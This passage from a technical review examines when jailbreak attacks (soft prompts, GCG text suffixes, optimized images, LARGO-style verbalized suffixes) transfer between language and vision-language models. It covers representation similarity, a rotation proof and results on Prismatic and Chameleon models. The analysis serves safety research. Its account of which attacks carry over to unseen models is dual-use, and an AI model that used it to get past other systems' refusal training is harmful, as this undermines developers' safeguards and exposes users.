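The researchers also did not run the same test with text. For comparison, they cite the 2023 suffix results, which come from other models. Meade and colleagues found little suffix transfer to several well-defended open models, so GCG suffixes might also have failed between many of these eight. We therefore know that soft prompts rarely transfer between these models, but not how much better text would have done.

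### Thirteen versions of one model

Soft prompts did transfer between closely related models. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3B model separately on three datasets of example answers and saved a copy every 200 steps, up to 800, which gave them 13 models including the original. Soft prompts trained on one of these usually worked on the others, including models fine-tuned on a different dataset, and many were as strong on the new model as on the one they were trained on.

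The images that Schaeffer and colleagues tested between related models mostly lost more of their effect. That may be because 800 steps of fine-tuning change a model very little.

A model's internal vectors can also help predict whether a text jailbreak will transfer to models fine-tuned from it. *One Leak Away* (2025) trained simple classifiers on the vectors that Llama 2 7B Chat computed for jailbreak prompts. Using vectors from about the fifteenth layer onward, the classifiers predicted with roughly 75% accuracy or better whether a prompt would also work on a fine-tuned descendant not used in their training.

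### Two measures of similarity

Gupta and colleagues attribute the transfer among the 13 models to the close alignment of their internal vectors. To measure it, they ran 100 passages of web text through two models and took one vector per passage from the same layer of each. If *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the two models' vectors for passage *i*, the average cosine similarity is

average over *i* of (*a*ᵢ · *b*ᵢ) / (|*a*ᵢ| |*b*ᵢ|).

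This measure equals 1 if the vectors always point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular on average. It was above 0.9 for every pair of fine-tuned models and below 0.05 for pairs of independent ones. A low value is expected between independent models because each starts training from its own random numbers, and nothing makes the seventh coordinate in one model correspond to the seventh in another. A soft prompt is a list of coordinates, so it has no fixed meaning outside the model it was made for. The researchers also prove a version of this for a simplified network.

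Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Nie and colleagues used to compare image encoders, ignores the choice of coordinates. It first computes, within each model, the dot product of every pair of passage vectors. This gives a table *K* for one model and *L* for the other, and the score measures how well the tables match:

CKA = Tr(*KL*) / √(Tr(*KK*) × Tr(*LL*)),

where Tr(*KL*) is the sum of the products of matching entries.

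Suppose one model represents three passages as (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and another represents them as (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The second set is the first rotated by 90 degrees. The two models' vectors for each passage are perpendicular, so their average cosine similarity is 0. But the dot product between any two passages is the same in both models, so CKA is 1.

CKA separated the two groups much less clearly. It was above 0.99 for all the fine-tuned pairs, but ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 for the independent pairs. Some independent models may therefore arrange passages in nearly the same pattern but in different coordinates, and a similar pattern is evidently not enough for a soft prompt to transfer.

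The high scores could also be partly an artifact. CKA normally subtracts each model's average vector first, but the formula in the paper omits this step. If the calculation also omitted it, anything common to all 100 passages would push the score toward 1. The sample is also small for such long vectors. With 100 passages and 4,096 coordinates, two models that produced random numbers would score about 0.98. Real models' vectors vary in far fewer directions, so the inflation is probably smaller, but a score of 0.99 is still weaker evidence of similarity than it looks.

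Cosine similarity fits the transfer results better, but every pair compared was either above 0.9 or below 0.05. We therefore can't tell from these results how much alignment a soft prompt needs, or whether transfer fades gradually as alignment falls. The 13 models also have nearly the same weights, so they would respond alike to almost any input. High cosine similarity may simply reflect how similar their weights are.

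### Ordinary soft prompts and learned mappings

If two models arrange their vectors in similar patterns, a mapping between their coordinates might let a soft prompt made for one model work on the other. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) gives some evidence for this. A linear map, fitted to examples, carried text representations from one independently trained model to another, and a classifier built for the second model kept most of its accuracy on the mapped representations.

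Su, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing*, tried this with harmless soft prompts. They considered direct reuse between different models infeasible, so they trained a small network to convert soft prompts for the 330-million-parameter RoBERTa into soft prompts for the 11-billion-parameter T5. They trained one version to imitate existing T5 soft prompts and another to improve T5's performance on the task with the converted prompt. The table shows T5's accuracy when the network was trained only on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. QNLI and SNLI are tasks of the same type, while IMDB asks whether a film review is positive.

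| Soft prompt given to T5 | MNLI, % | QNLI, % | SNLI, % | IMDB, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on T5 for each task | 90.5 | 95.2 | 93.4 | 96.5 |
| Random vectors | 31.8 | 49.3 | 31.9 | 49.7 |
| Converted, by imitation | 90.5 | 49.0 | 32.9 | 49.6 |
| Converted, by task performance | 89.8 | 82.7 | 88.2 | 49.7 |

Training the network by imitation worked only on the training task. Training it on performance also worked on related tasks, but did no better than random vectors on film reviews. The network had apparently learned to make T5 do one type of task rather than to translate between the two models in general.

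Soft prompts are hard to transfer between models partly because a task has no single correct soft prompt. Su and colleagues trained soft prompts for the same task on the same model with different seeds, and the prompts' average cosine similarity was only 0.48 on RoBERTa and 0.29 on T5. The neurons a soft prompt activated predicted whether it would work on another task somewhat better than the distance between the vectors did.

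Later work also trains something new for each target. *How Reliable Are AI-Generated-Text Detectors?* (2023) uses a similar network, trained on the new model, to move soft prompts that help generated text evade detection. *PromptEmbedder* (2026) trains a small adapter for every new model, because models differ in the length and arrangement of their embeddings. By the strict definition, none of this is a transfer attack, because the attacker uses the target to train the mapping. An attacker who can do that could usually train a soft prompt on the target directly.

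*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports a partial exception. Its soft prompts, of one to three vectors each, help the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B find objects in specialized images such as medical scans. On that model, they beat handwritten instructions by 2.9 points on a 100-point scale. When inserted unchanged into the newer Qwen3.5-9B, they raised its score by 0.8 points. This gain is small, and both models come from the same developer, but it suggests that a soft prompt can keep some of its effect from one version of a model to the next.

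### Rounding vectors to the nearest words

An attacker could instead try to turn the vectors into text, which any language model can accept as input. The obvious method is to replace each vector with the token whose embedding is closest, but the resulting text often bears little relation to what the soft prompt does.

*Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) showed that a soft prompt can work well even when the words nearest its vectors have nothing to do with its task. The researchers trained soft prompts for five classification tasks on GPT-2, with an added penalty that kept the vectors close to one of 62 chosen texts, which were either instructions for unrelated tasks or random sentences. On average, the soft prompts rounded almost exactly to the chosen text on four of the tasks and slightly less exactly on the fifth, yet they lost at most about 2% of their accuracy. One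 that rounded to an instruction about combining two facts sorted news stories by topic with 89.2% accuracy. Soft prompts that rounded to a correct description of their task did no better than those that rounded to irrelevant text.

This is possible because infinitely many vectors round to the same token. The layers above can respond very differently to two of these, even if the vectors are close together. On one task, the loss of accuracy shrank from 1.2% on the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.2% on the largest.

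Rounding can therefore remove the part of the vector that makes the attack succeed. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) describes an optimized embedding that keeps a reasoning model from finishing its reasoning. After rounding, the attack's loss typically returned to its level before the embedding was optimized. Wen and colleagues tried to avoid this by rounding the vectors at every step of the search, but their method did poorly at jailbreaks in tests reported in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026).

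### Letting the model put its vectors into words

Two recent methods have the source model describe the vectors instead. *LARGO* (Li, Wang and Mao, 2025) optimizes a soft suffix for a harmful request, has the model summarize the suffix as if it were a message, and attaches the resulting text to the request. If that fails, it converts the text back into vectors and continues the search. The final suffixes are readable but seem unrelated to the request. Some are remarks about office software or a delivery.

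These texts transferred better than GCG suffixes in eight of nine pairs of source and target models. The new method's suffixes that had worked on their source model succeeded on 7.6% to 31.4% of the same requests on other models, compared with 0.9% to 12.5% for GCG. The best result was for transfer between two sizes of Llama 2. The judge checked for keywords from the request and the absence of refusal phrases, which probably overstates both methods' success rates. On Llama 2 7B as the source, the new method's rate fell from 42% to 28% under the stricter StrongREJECT judge.

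It is less certain that the texts carry over what optimization added to the vectors. As a control, Li, Wang and Mao had the models put random vectors into words. These texts succeeded on only 2.0% to 5.5% of requests, against 42% to 79% for texts from optimized vectors. But the optimized attack could go through up to 15 rounds per request. If the control had only one try per request, 15 independent tries would have raised its success rate to between 26% and 57%. Optimization would still have helped, but by much less than the raw difference in success rates.

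*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) reports a harmless experiment in which a vector trained on one model led to an ordinary word that also affected another. The researchers added one new word to the vocabulary of Google's open model Gemma and trained only the word's embedding, so that Gemma replied in a single sentence when asked for an answer described by that word. When they asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word, one of its suggestions was "lack". Asking Gemma for a "lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same phrase cut the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a closed model, from 37 sentences to 4.

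The learned embedding cannot be typed into Gemini, but the ordinary word can, and it affects both models in a way people would not expect from its meaning. Single words usually preserve only part of the effect. Across seven such concepts on Gemma, the embeddings achieved 92% of the intended change in behavior on average, the best synonyms 39%, and longer descriptions 83%. Hewitt and colleagues call the "lack" test informal. Both models also come from Google, so the odd association might not extend to other companies' models.

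## Shared input space and private representations

Soft prompts usually fail on independently trained models, probably because each model has its own internal coordinates. An input-space attack changes something that every model receives in the same form, such as a string or a grid of pixels, while a representation-space attack changes the vectors that one model computes internally. Gupta and colleagues hypothesize more generally that input-space attacks can transfer, but that representation-space attacks transfer only if the two models' vectors are aligned.

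A text suffix is an attack in input space, and a soft prompt is an attack in representation space. Jailbreak images are harder to classify because the attacker changes pixels, which every model receives, yet Gupta and colleagues argue that these images behave like attacks in representation space. Without that argument, the hypothesis would not explain why jailbreak images fail to transfer.

### Two networks that compute the same function

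Gupta and colleagues prove their point for a very simple network. It turns an input *x* into a list of *H* internal numbers, φ(*x*), and combines them into one score,

*f*(*x*) = *w* · φ(*x*),

where *w* is a fixed list of *H* weights. Let a high score stand for a harmful answer. Now take an orthogonal matrix *Q*, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths, and build a second network with

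φ′(*x*) = *Q*⁻¹φ(*x*) and *w*′ = *Q*ᵀ*w*.

The two changes cancel out:

*w*′ · φ′(*x*) = *w*ᵀ*QQ*⁻¹φ(*x*) = *w* · φ(*x*).

Any given input therefore gets the same score from every network, even if an attacker has altered it, so an attack on the input transfers perfectly.

An attack on the internal vector adds δ to φ(*x*). This raises the first network's score by *w* · δ and the second's by *w*′ · δ = *w* · (*Q*δ), which is the effect the rotated attack *Q*δ would have on the first network.

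For example, if a network has two internal numbers, with *w* = (1, 0) and φ(*x*) = (3, 5), its score is 3. Rotating both vectors by 90 degrees gives a second network with *w*′ = (0, −1) and φ′(*x*) = (5, −3), and its score is also 3. Adding δ = (2, 0) to the first network's internal vector raises its score to 5. Adding the same δ in the second network changes the internal vector to (7, −3), but the score is still 3.

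If the attacker can add a vector of only a certain length, the best choice is a δ parallel to *w*. The fraction of its effect that survives in the second network is

*R* = (*w* · *Qw*) / |*w*|²,

which is the cosine of the angle between *w* and *Qw*. For a random *Q*, the vector *Qw* points in a random direction, so *R* behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of the *H* coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/*H*. Positive and negative values are equally likely. *R* therefore has mean 0 and variance 1/*H*.

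Many language models with about 8 billion parameters use vectors of 4,096 numbers. With *H* = 4,096, the average size of *R*, ignoring its sign, is about √(2/(π*H*)) ≈ 0.012. An attack that raises the source's score by 10 points changes the target's score by about 0.12 points, and is as likely to lower it as to raise it. Much larger fractions are very rare, because

P(|*R*| ≥ *t*) ≤ 2 exp(−(*H* − 1)*t*²/2).

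For *t* = 0.1, this limit is below 3 in a billion.

Two statements in the paper are too strong. As *H* grows, the harm that transfers typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√*H*, not exponentially, so a network with four times as many coordinates keeps half as much of the effect. The chance of keeping any fixed fraction, such as a tenth, does shrink exponentially. The paper also makes *w*ᵀ*Q* = *w*ᵀ a condition for transfer, but this is necessary only for every possible δ to keep its full effect. A particular δ can keep its full effect even if the rotation moves *w*. For example, with *w* = (1, 0) and δ = (1, 1), a clockwise rotation by 90 degrees moves *w* and turns δ into (1, −1), but the effect is 1 both before and after.

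### How far real models fit the proof

Two real models never compute exactly the same function, but, as in the proof, each model's internal vectors can be changed without changing what it computes. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, work out which changes are possible. If a model's layers read its internal vectors directly, one could stretch, skew or rotate all the vectors and adjust the weights to cancel the change. The language models they study rescale each vector to a standard length before a layer reads it, so the weights can essentially cancel only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling. The orthogonal *Q* in the proof is therefore a reasonable choice.

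The rescaling also limits how much an attacker gains by making δ longer. Without a limit on the length of δ, the attacker could make it about 80 times longer, which would roughly restore the full effect on the second network in the half of cases where *R* is positive. The extra length has much less effect on a layer that responds mainly to a vector's direction.

Murphy and Brostow tested whether real models differ mainly by a rotation. For each of thousands of words, they computed the vector at an inner layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words, then used it to carry the vectors for 300 other words from one model to the other. Pushing a model toward "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely than "carburetor", so they compared each carried vector's effects on other words with those of the target model's own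 vector. Across 56 source-target pairs from different model families, the rank correlation was 0.78 in the middle layers and 0.72 in late ones, about 92% of what the best linear map achieved. With rotations fitted to shuffled words, the correlation was zero or slightly negative.

A wrong rotation is thus about as useless as the proof implies. The right rotation recovers much of the effect, but the attacker needs the target's weights to fit it, as with the learned mappings for soft prompts. The experiment also moved vectors for ordinary words between models without chat training, so it doesn't show that a rotation can carry over an attack on refusals.

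### The same attack outside and inside a classifier

The experiment closest to the proof used the ten small classifiers that Gupta and colleagues had trained, all copies of the 18-layer convolutional network ResNet18. The researchers optimized universal perturbations on one copy, the source, each meant to work on many different photographs. Perturbations added to the pixels worked about as well on the other copies as on the source, or slightly less well. At every inner layer the researchers tried, including the fifth, perturbations added to the vectors worked on the source but had almost no effect on the other copies.

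This is good evidence for half of the hypothesis, because the experiment changed only where the attack was applied and kept the networks, photographs and goal the same. The copies didn't compute exactly the same function, so attacks on pixels can transfer between models whose outputs differ somewhat.

Each layer of a convolutional network produces a stack of feature maps, called channels, in an arbitrary order. The private coordinates of two copies can therefore differ by a reordering of channels, which is simpler than a rotation. One copy may detect vertical edges in its 7th channel and another in its 200th, so a vector that strengthens the 7th channel changes a different feature in each copy.

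*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, the revised version of the paper, reports that attacks on internal vectors also fail to transfer between classifiers trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. It was a spotlight talk at ICLR's *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI* workshop in April 2026.

However, a shared input does not guarantee such high transfer. When Abdullah and colleagues tried altered recordings on copies of a single speech recognizer, fewer than half transferred. The hypothesis is only that attacks on inputs *can* transfer, so failures like this cannot refute it. To predict anything about a particular attack, it needs a further condition on how similar the two models are.

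### Text suffixes on vision-language models

Gupta and colleagues next tried text on the type of model where images had failed, using 16 vision-language models from the Prismatic suite whose language models had safety training. For each of eight pairs from the same family, such as two models built on Gemma, they used GCG to find a suffix that worked on both. They then tested each suffix on the other 14 models with new requests and no image. Every suffix transferred to some of them, but the success rate ranged from 0 to 100% across targets.

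Some of these targets were close relatives of the source models. The 18 models that Schaeffer and colleagues added to the suite use six language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 8B, Llama 2 Chat, Llama 3, Mistral and Phi 3), with three versions of each. One source pair in the suffix experiment was Gemma 8B with the SigLIP encoder and Gemma 2B with an encoder that combines DINOv2 and SigLIP. The models tested also included Gemma 8B with the combined encoder. The encoder does nothing without an image, so a suffix that transfers between the two Gemma 8B models is transferring between versions of the same language model that were fine-tuned with different encoders. Up to four of the 14 targets for the Gemma pair could be relatives of this kind.

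Some suffixes did transfer between model families. When a suffix optimized on two Mistral models was used on a Gemma 8B model, the answers ranged from the lowest rating on the judge's scale to the highest, which is for answers both harmful and useful. This is one example, so it doesn't establish a success rate, and a few of those requests might have succeeded without the suffix. Meade and colleagues had found text-only Gemma models resistant, but image training may also have weakened refusals in the models built on them.

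Shared language models make transfer between unrelated models look more common than it is, but they cannot explain why suffixes transferred more often than images. Jailbreak images failed to transfer even between Prismatic models that started from the same language model. On models from the same suite, suffixes sometimes transferred and images almost never did. This experiment is the best evidence so far that the difference between text and images isn't simply due to which models researchers tested. The comparison is imperfect because the two studies used different judges and different numbers of source models.

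### Attacks placed after the projector

Gupta and colleagues looked for the point where images stop transferring by comparing the vectors that vision-language models compute for 100 small photographs. They compared the vectors after the vision encoder, after the projector and in the last layer of the language model. Just after the projector, no two models had similar vectors. By the last layer, models built on the same language model again had very similar vectors.

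Two models can start from quite different vectors for a photograph of a frog and still arrive at much the same internal result. This is possible because training only requires each projector to produce vectors that its own language model can use, and a language model can evidently use many different vectors for the same content. Likewise, the soft prompts that Su and colleagues trained for one task on one model differed widely depending on the random seed.

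Gupta and colleagues then optimized attacks directly on the projected vectors, leaving out the encoder and the projector. These attacks did transfer to other vision-language models. They conclude that the projectors prevent image jailbreaks from transferring, while the language models behind them are similar enough for attacks to transfer.

An attack on projected vectors is a soft prompt that starts from a picture. Under the researchers' hypothesis, it should transfer only between language models that use nearly the same coordinates. Soft prompts failed to transfer between Llama 8B and Mistral 7B even though both use embeddings of 4,096 numbers, so equal embedding length is not enough. The transfer is easiest to understand between models built from the same language model, and the Prismatic suite has many of those. Language models with different names can also be related. For example, the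 suite's version of Vicuna is a fine-tuned Llama 2. For related models, the result extends the finding that soft prompts transfer between fine-tuned versions of one model, but it would not show that attacks on vectors transfer between unrelated models.

The experiment also bears on the comparison between one-stage and two-stage models, which left open whether the image failed in the projector or in the language model. If attacks inserted after the projector transfer between two models but images do not, that points to the projector, although the two attacks also differ in strength. The attacker can give a projected vector any value, while an image can produce only the vectors that the encoder and projector allow, and a stronger attack may work despite differences between the models that would stop a weaker one. A more direct test would take a jailbreak image that works on one model, compute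 its vectors after that model's projector, and insert exactly those vectors into the other model.

### Are pixels a shared input?

Models can share an image as input just as they can share a string. In the proof, a change to the input transfers perfectly however much the models' internal coordinates differ, and a projector is just another part of the network between the input and the answer. Taken alone, the proof therefore counts against the claim that private projectors stop image attacks from transferring.

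*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* attributes the difference in transfer between text and images to how each enters a model. Text enters every model through a shared, discrete tokenizer, whereas images pass through continuous projectors that developers train separately, so the projectors do not align. The same change to an image therefore produces perpendicular vectors in different models, and the attack does not transfer.

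The trouble with this reply is that text also produces nearly perpendicular vectors in different models, as the low cosine similarities between independent language models showed, yet suffixes sometimes transfer between such models. Perpendicular vectors therefore can't be what stops an attack on the input from transferring.

Classifiers pose a similar problem for this explanation. Each of the ten ResNet18 copies had its own first layer for turning pixels into continuous features, yet adversarial noise on the pixels still transferred between them. Images optimized to match a goal image's embedding also often change how commercial models describe them, even though those models use private projectors. Cui and colleagues report jailbreak images that transfer between vision-language models. The table compares these cases.

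| Attack | Does every model receive the altered input? | Does each model convert it into vectors of its own? | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on pixels, copies of one classifier | Yes | Yes | Nearly complete |
| Embedding-matching images | Yes | Yes | Often high |
| Jailbreak images in the Prismatic suite | Yes | Yes | Almost none, except between close relatives |
| Text suffixes | Yes | Yes | From none to complete |
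| Soft prompts, independent models | No | No | Almost none |
| Soft prompts, fine-tuned versions of one model | No | No | Usually high |

The hypothesis explains the two soft-prompt rows well. In the other four rows, the attacks all enter the same way by both criteria, but the results cover the whole range.

Unlike the networks in the proof, real models do not compute the same function. They may agree closely on ordinary photographs and still disagree about strange ones. For example, two models might score an image using a feature *a*, which measures what the photograph shows, and a feature *b*, which measures a faint pattern that never occurs in normal photographs. The first model computes *a* + 5*b* and the second *a* − 5*b*. On every normal photograph, *b* is 0 and the scores are equal. An attacker who adds the pattern until *b* = 1 raises the first score by 5 and lowers the second by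 5. The attack fails to transfer even though it changes only pixels and neither model has rotated coordinates.

The projectors can still be part of the explanation if the claim is about the functions that models learn instead of the coordinates they use. A language model is trained on each common token in a vast number of sentences, so training determines fairly closely what the model does with it. The projector is trained on far fewer examples. These teach the projector and its language model how to treat ordinary pictures, but don't determine how they treat the vectors that an adversarial image produces, so different models could treat those vectors differently.

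Gupta and colleagues suggest something close to this in their discussion. Using an analogy from earlier research, they propose that successful language models all end up with roughly the same internals, while each projector-based vision system is different. They think such systems extract brittle features from images and handle text more robustly. This is a plausible explanation of why text and images differ, but neither the rotation proof nor the comparison of vectors on ordinary photographs establishes it. Establishing it would require measuring whether two models disagree more about unusual images than about unusual strings, ideally before anyone attacks the models. The explanation also has to account for why models agree as often as they do about near-gibberish suffixes, which are also far from anything in normal training.

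According to *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, the mismatch between separately trained components acts as a natural defense against transfer attacks. It offers little protection against some attacks on images, as shown by commercial models that misdescribe altered photographs. A developer could rely on this defense against jailbreaks only until someone finds a search that gets around it, and the results of Cui and colleagues suggest that such searches exist.

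For text as for images, a shared input space gives an attack the chance to transfer, but whether it does depends on how similarly the two models respond to it. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, a 2026 study of 33 jailbreaks on 20 open models, found that transfer depended on how strongly a jailbreak worked on its source model and how similarly the two models represented harmless prompts. Jailbreaks that gave the model a persona transferred far more often than those that put the request into a cipher. Every model receives the enciphered text in the same form, but the jailbreak works only if the target can decode it, and models differ in this skill.

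### What convergence between models would change

If transfer depends on how similar models' representations are, attacks might transfer better as models improve. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Its evidence is that as vision models and language models get larger, they agree more closely on which pieces of data are near each other. Gupta and colleagues speculate that this convergence might eventually allow one attack on internal vectors to work on every model.

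Their own proof shows why that does not follow. Rotating a model's vectors leaves all the distances between them unchanged, so the two networks in the proof are as similar as they could be under Huh and colleagues' hypothesis. Yet an attack on the vectors of one keeps about 1% of its effect on the other. Convergence of distances would help an attacker who can fit a rotation between the models, but not one who inserts the same vector into a model they know nothing about.

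It is also uncertain whether distances converge at all. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that similarity scores can be inflated by greater model size and by the way researchers combine the scores of many layers, as *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains. They corrected for this by shuffling the data to see what scores arise by chance. Measures of overall similarity, including centered kernel alignment, then mostly stopped rising with model size. Models did increasingly agree on which items were nearest neighbors, but not on the distances between them.

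Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself may have removed the trend. They trace this effect to correcting the highest score across many layers, and conclude that overall convergence is still an open question. Murphy and Brostow used a version of centered kernel alignment that corrects for small samples. They found that agreement between language models from different families rose with size only up to about a billion parameters, then leveled off. Nearly all the models in the transfer experiments are already larger than that, so by this measure, attacks would not transfer noticeably better between the next generation of language models.

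For images, the evidence is mixed. *Vision-Language Models Fail to Generalize Across Modalities*, also from 2026, reports that no linear map can align a vision-language model's representations of pictures with its representations of text. It argues that larger models are unlikely to do better, because pictures and words carry different information. Murphy and Brostow nevertheless transferred word vectors from text-only models into the image-processing part of Qwen3-VL-2B. In one case, they took the difference between Llama 3.1 8B's vectors for "elephant" and "dog", rotated it and added it to the patches of a dog photograph. The model then reported an elephant. When they altered one half of pictures made of two photographs side by side, the model named the new object in only that half 92% of the time.

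The two findings may be compatible because the studies compare different things. Murphy and Brostow matched vectors by their effect on the model's output. When they compared average patch vectors directly with the vectors of language models, without fitting a map, they found no detectable common structure either. Two models can therefore have a similar set of directions that lead to the word "elephant" even if they encode pictures of elephants quite differently.

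These studies all measure agreement on ordinary words and pictures, but a jailbreak image relies on how a model responds to something its training never covered, so the results don't directly show whether jailbreak images will transfer. If agreement also extends to unusual data as models grow, jailbreak images should begin to transfer between unrelated models. Raw soft prompts should still fail, because making models larger doesn't give them a shared coordinate system. Researchers could test both predictions by training suites like Prismatic at several sizes, with separately pretrained language models, and running both attacks at each size.

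## Tokenization and the number of choices an attacker has

A text suffix consists of a few whole tokens, while an image gives the attacker hundreds of thousands of finely adjustable values. This difference suggests two explanations of transfer. The first is that an attack built from whole tokens must use units that appeared in every model's training data, so it should have similar effects on different models. The second is that when few attacks are possible, a search is unlikely to find one that works on the source model by accident. Experiments on suffixes cannot distinguish these explanations, because suffixes are both discrete and short. Experiments on images that a model converts into tokens can, because those images are discrete but made of many tokens.

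### Counting the possible attacks

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest the second explanation for the failure of their jailbreak images. A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 can take 160,000²⁰ forms, or about 10¹⁰⁴. Picking one takes about 346 bits, or yes-or-no choices. Their images had 512 × 512 pixels, with three color values per pixel and 256 possible levels for each value. That allows roughly 10 to the power of 1.9 million possible images, and picking one takes 6.3 million bits, about 18,000 times as many as for the suffix.

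Both figures are upper limits. Vicuna's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, which reduces the suffix to 299 bits. Software resizes an image before the encoder processes it, which leaves 1.2 million bits at the common size of 224 × 224 pixels. Many images of that size differ so little that the encoder computes almost the same features from them.

An experiment on an image classifier suggests how much of this freedom an attacker can use. In *Multi-attacks*, Fort (2023) looked for a single noise pattern that would make the classifier assign each of many pictures its own label, chosen at random from 1,000. At 224 × 224 pixels, a short search succeeded on every picture in groups of up to about 160. Choosing 160 such labels takes about 1,600 bits, a tiny part of the 1.2 million available. The number of pictures also seemed to grow only with the logarithm of the resolution, so each doubling of the image's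 width and height added about the same number of pictures, although it quadrupled the number of pixels. The number of possible images therefore greatly overstates the attacker's useful freedom, though that freedom is still large.

### Why more choices could mean less transfer

Suppose, for illustration, that a random input jailbreaks any given model with a probability of 1 in 2⁴⁰⁰, independently of other models. Then almost certainly none of 2³⁴⁶ suffixes would work by accident. If a search still finds one that works, it must work for some other reason, perhaps because part of it resembles an instruction, and that reason may apply to other models too.

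For images, by contrast, requiring the attack to jailbreak one model uses up only 400 of the 6.3 million bits, and requiring it to jailbreak eight models uses up only 3,200. An enormous number of accidental solutions remain in both cases, so the search succeeds easily, but the image it finds still has only a 1 in 2⁴⁰⁰ chance of working on a ninth model. With these made-up numbers, the accidental solutions would run out only after about 15,700 source models.

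This fits two results from Schaeffer and colleagues. An image optimized against eight models took about as many steps as an image optimized against one, and it still did not transfer. They compare the first result to Fort's multi-attacks. But when Fort attacked groups of up to ten small classifiers, one pattern could change the classification of fewer pictures as the group grew, even though the pattern only had to fool the group's average output.

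The argument's weak point is its assumption that models respond independently. A larger space also contains more attacks that work on many models, such as images with legible text. Transfer suffers only if the search is more likely to find an attack specific to one model than a general one, and counting inputs cannot establish that.

### Control over a language model's output

Language models allow a closer comparison between discrete and continuous attacks, because an attacker can change either the tokens or their embeddings. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much output each kind of change could control. He added optimized vectors to the embeddings of the first few tokens of a random text, then checked whether the model continued with an exact sequence of random tokens. The longest sequence that he could force half the time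 followed the rule

output tokens = κ × *f* × *a* / *n*,

where *a* is the number of embeddings under attack, *f* is the fraction of each embedding's numbers that the attacker may change, and *n* is the number of different texts that the same change must work on. The constant κ depends on the model. Doubling the number of embeddings doubles the length of the sequence, while requiring the attack to work on twice as many texts halves it.

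To compare models, Fort converted both sides to bits. Each number in an embedding has 16 bits. If an embedding has *d* numbers and the vocabulary has *V* tokens, then

input bits per output bit = 16*d* / (κ × log₂ *V*).

For the smallest model in the Pythia series, this gives 16 × 512 / (24.2 × 15.6), or about 22.

| Model and attack | Numbers per embedding | Output tokens per attacked token | Input bits per output bit |
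|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M, embeddings | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia 160M, embeddings | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia 410M, embeddings | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia 1.4B, embeddings | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia 2.8B, embeddings | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Pythia 70M, replaced tokens | – | 0.12 | 8.3 |

On the 70M model, changing one embedding controlled about 200 times as much output as replacing one token, but tokens were more than twice as effective per bit. Embeddings therefore controlled more output because they gave the attacker more bits. This supports the explanation based on the number of choices over the one based on discreteness, at least for an attack's strength on its source model.

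The same figures suggest why a text suffix might have to rely on something that models share. At 0.12 output tokens per attacked token, a 20-token suffix could force only two or three arbitrary tokens. Suffix searches aim for longer compliant openings, but these are not arbitrary, because they restate the request as any model would when it complies. A suffix may therefore only need to push the model toward a response it can already give, and other models can give that response too. By contrast, 80 freely chosen embeddings could force nearly 2,000 arbitrary tokens on the smallest model, if the rule still held for such a long attack.

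This is a long extrapolation. Fort did not test transfer, and his targets were random tokens rather than answers that a model had learned to refuse. His token search also went through the positions only once, so a better search might control more output with the same number of tokens.

### Chameleon: images made of tokens

Meta's Chameleon models turn an image into tokens and process them together with text tokens, without a projector. According to *MoMa* (2024), which builds on the design, a 512 × 512 image becomes 1,024 tokens from a learned list of 8,192. Each image token therefore carries at most 13 bits, and the whole image at most 13,312. That is less than 1/400 of the 6.3 million bits in the pixels, but about 40 times as many as in a suffix of 20 text tokens.

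Rando and colleagues, the second group that could not get jailbreak images to transfer, attacked these models in 2024. Their first obstacle was the tokenizer, which computes a vector for each part of the image and replaces it with the nearest entry on the learned list. A small change to a pixel usually leaves the entry the same and occasionally switches it to another, so the gradient doesn't show which way to change the pixel. During the search, the researchers replaced this step with a continuous approximation so that they could compute useful gradients for the pixels.

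The resulting images got the attacked model to give harmful information for 72.5% of requests. They succeeded more often than text attacks with the same objective and needed a third of the computation, although the search covered about 50 times as many input tokens. Text attacks transferred better to other models. Images made on the 7B version of Chameleon succeeded on 0% of requests to the 30B version and 10.0% of requests to LLaVA, which complied with 8.8% without an attack. Text suffixes succeeded on 6.3% and 41.3%, respectively.

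The two sizes of Chameleon probably receive identical tokens from the same image, since *Analyzing The Language of Visual Tokens* (2024) lists a single image tokenizer for the whole family. If so, the adversarial images failed to transfer even though both models received the same discrete tokens. Separately trained projectors cannot explain the failure either, because Chameleon has none. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the Chameleon models represent images too differently for attacks to transfer, but they did not test models of this type.

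Several details weaken the comparison. The 30B model refused nearly everything, so its results are weak evidence about any attack. The published percentages are all multiples of 1/80, which suggests 80 test requests. If so, suffixes succeeded on five requests and images on none, and chance alone would produce that gap about 6% of the time. The gap on LLaVA, 33 requests against 8, is much clearer. But LLaVA processes images with its own encoder and projector, so it never receives Chameleon's image tokens. Its language model, Vicuna, is also one of the easiest to attack with suffixes.

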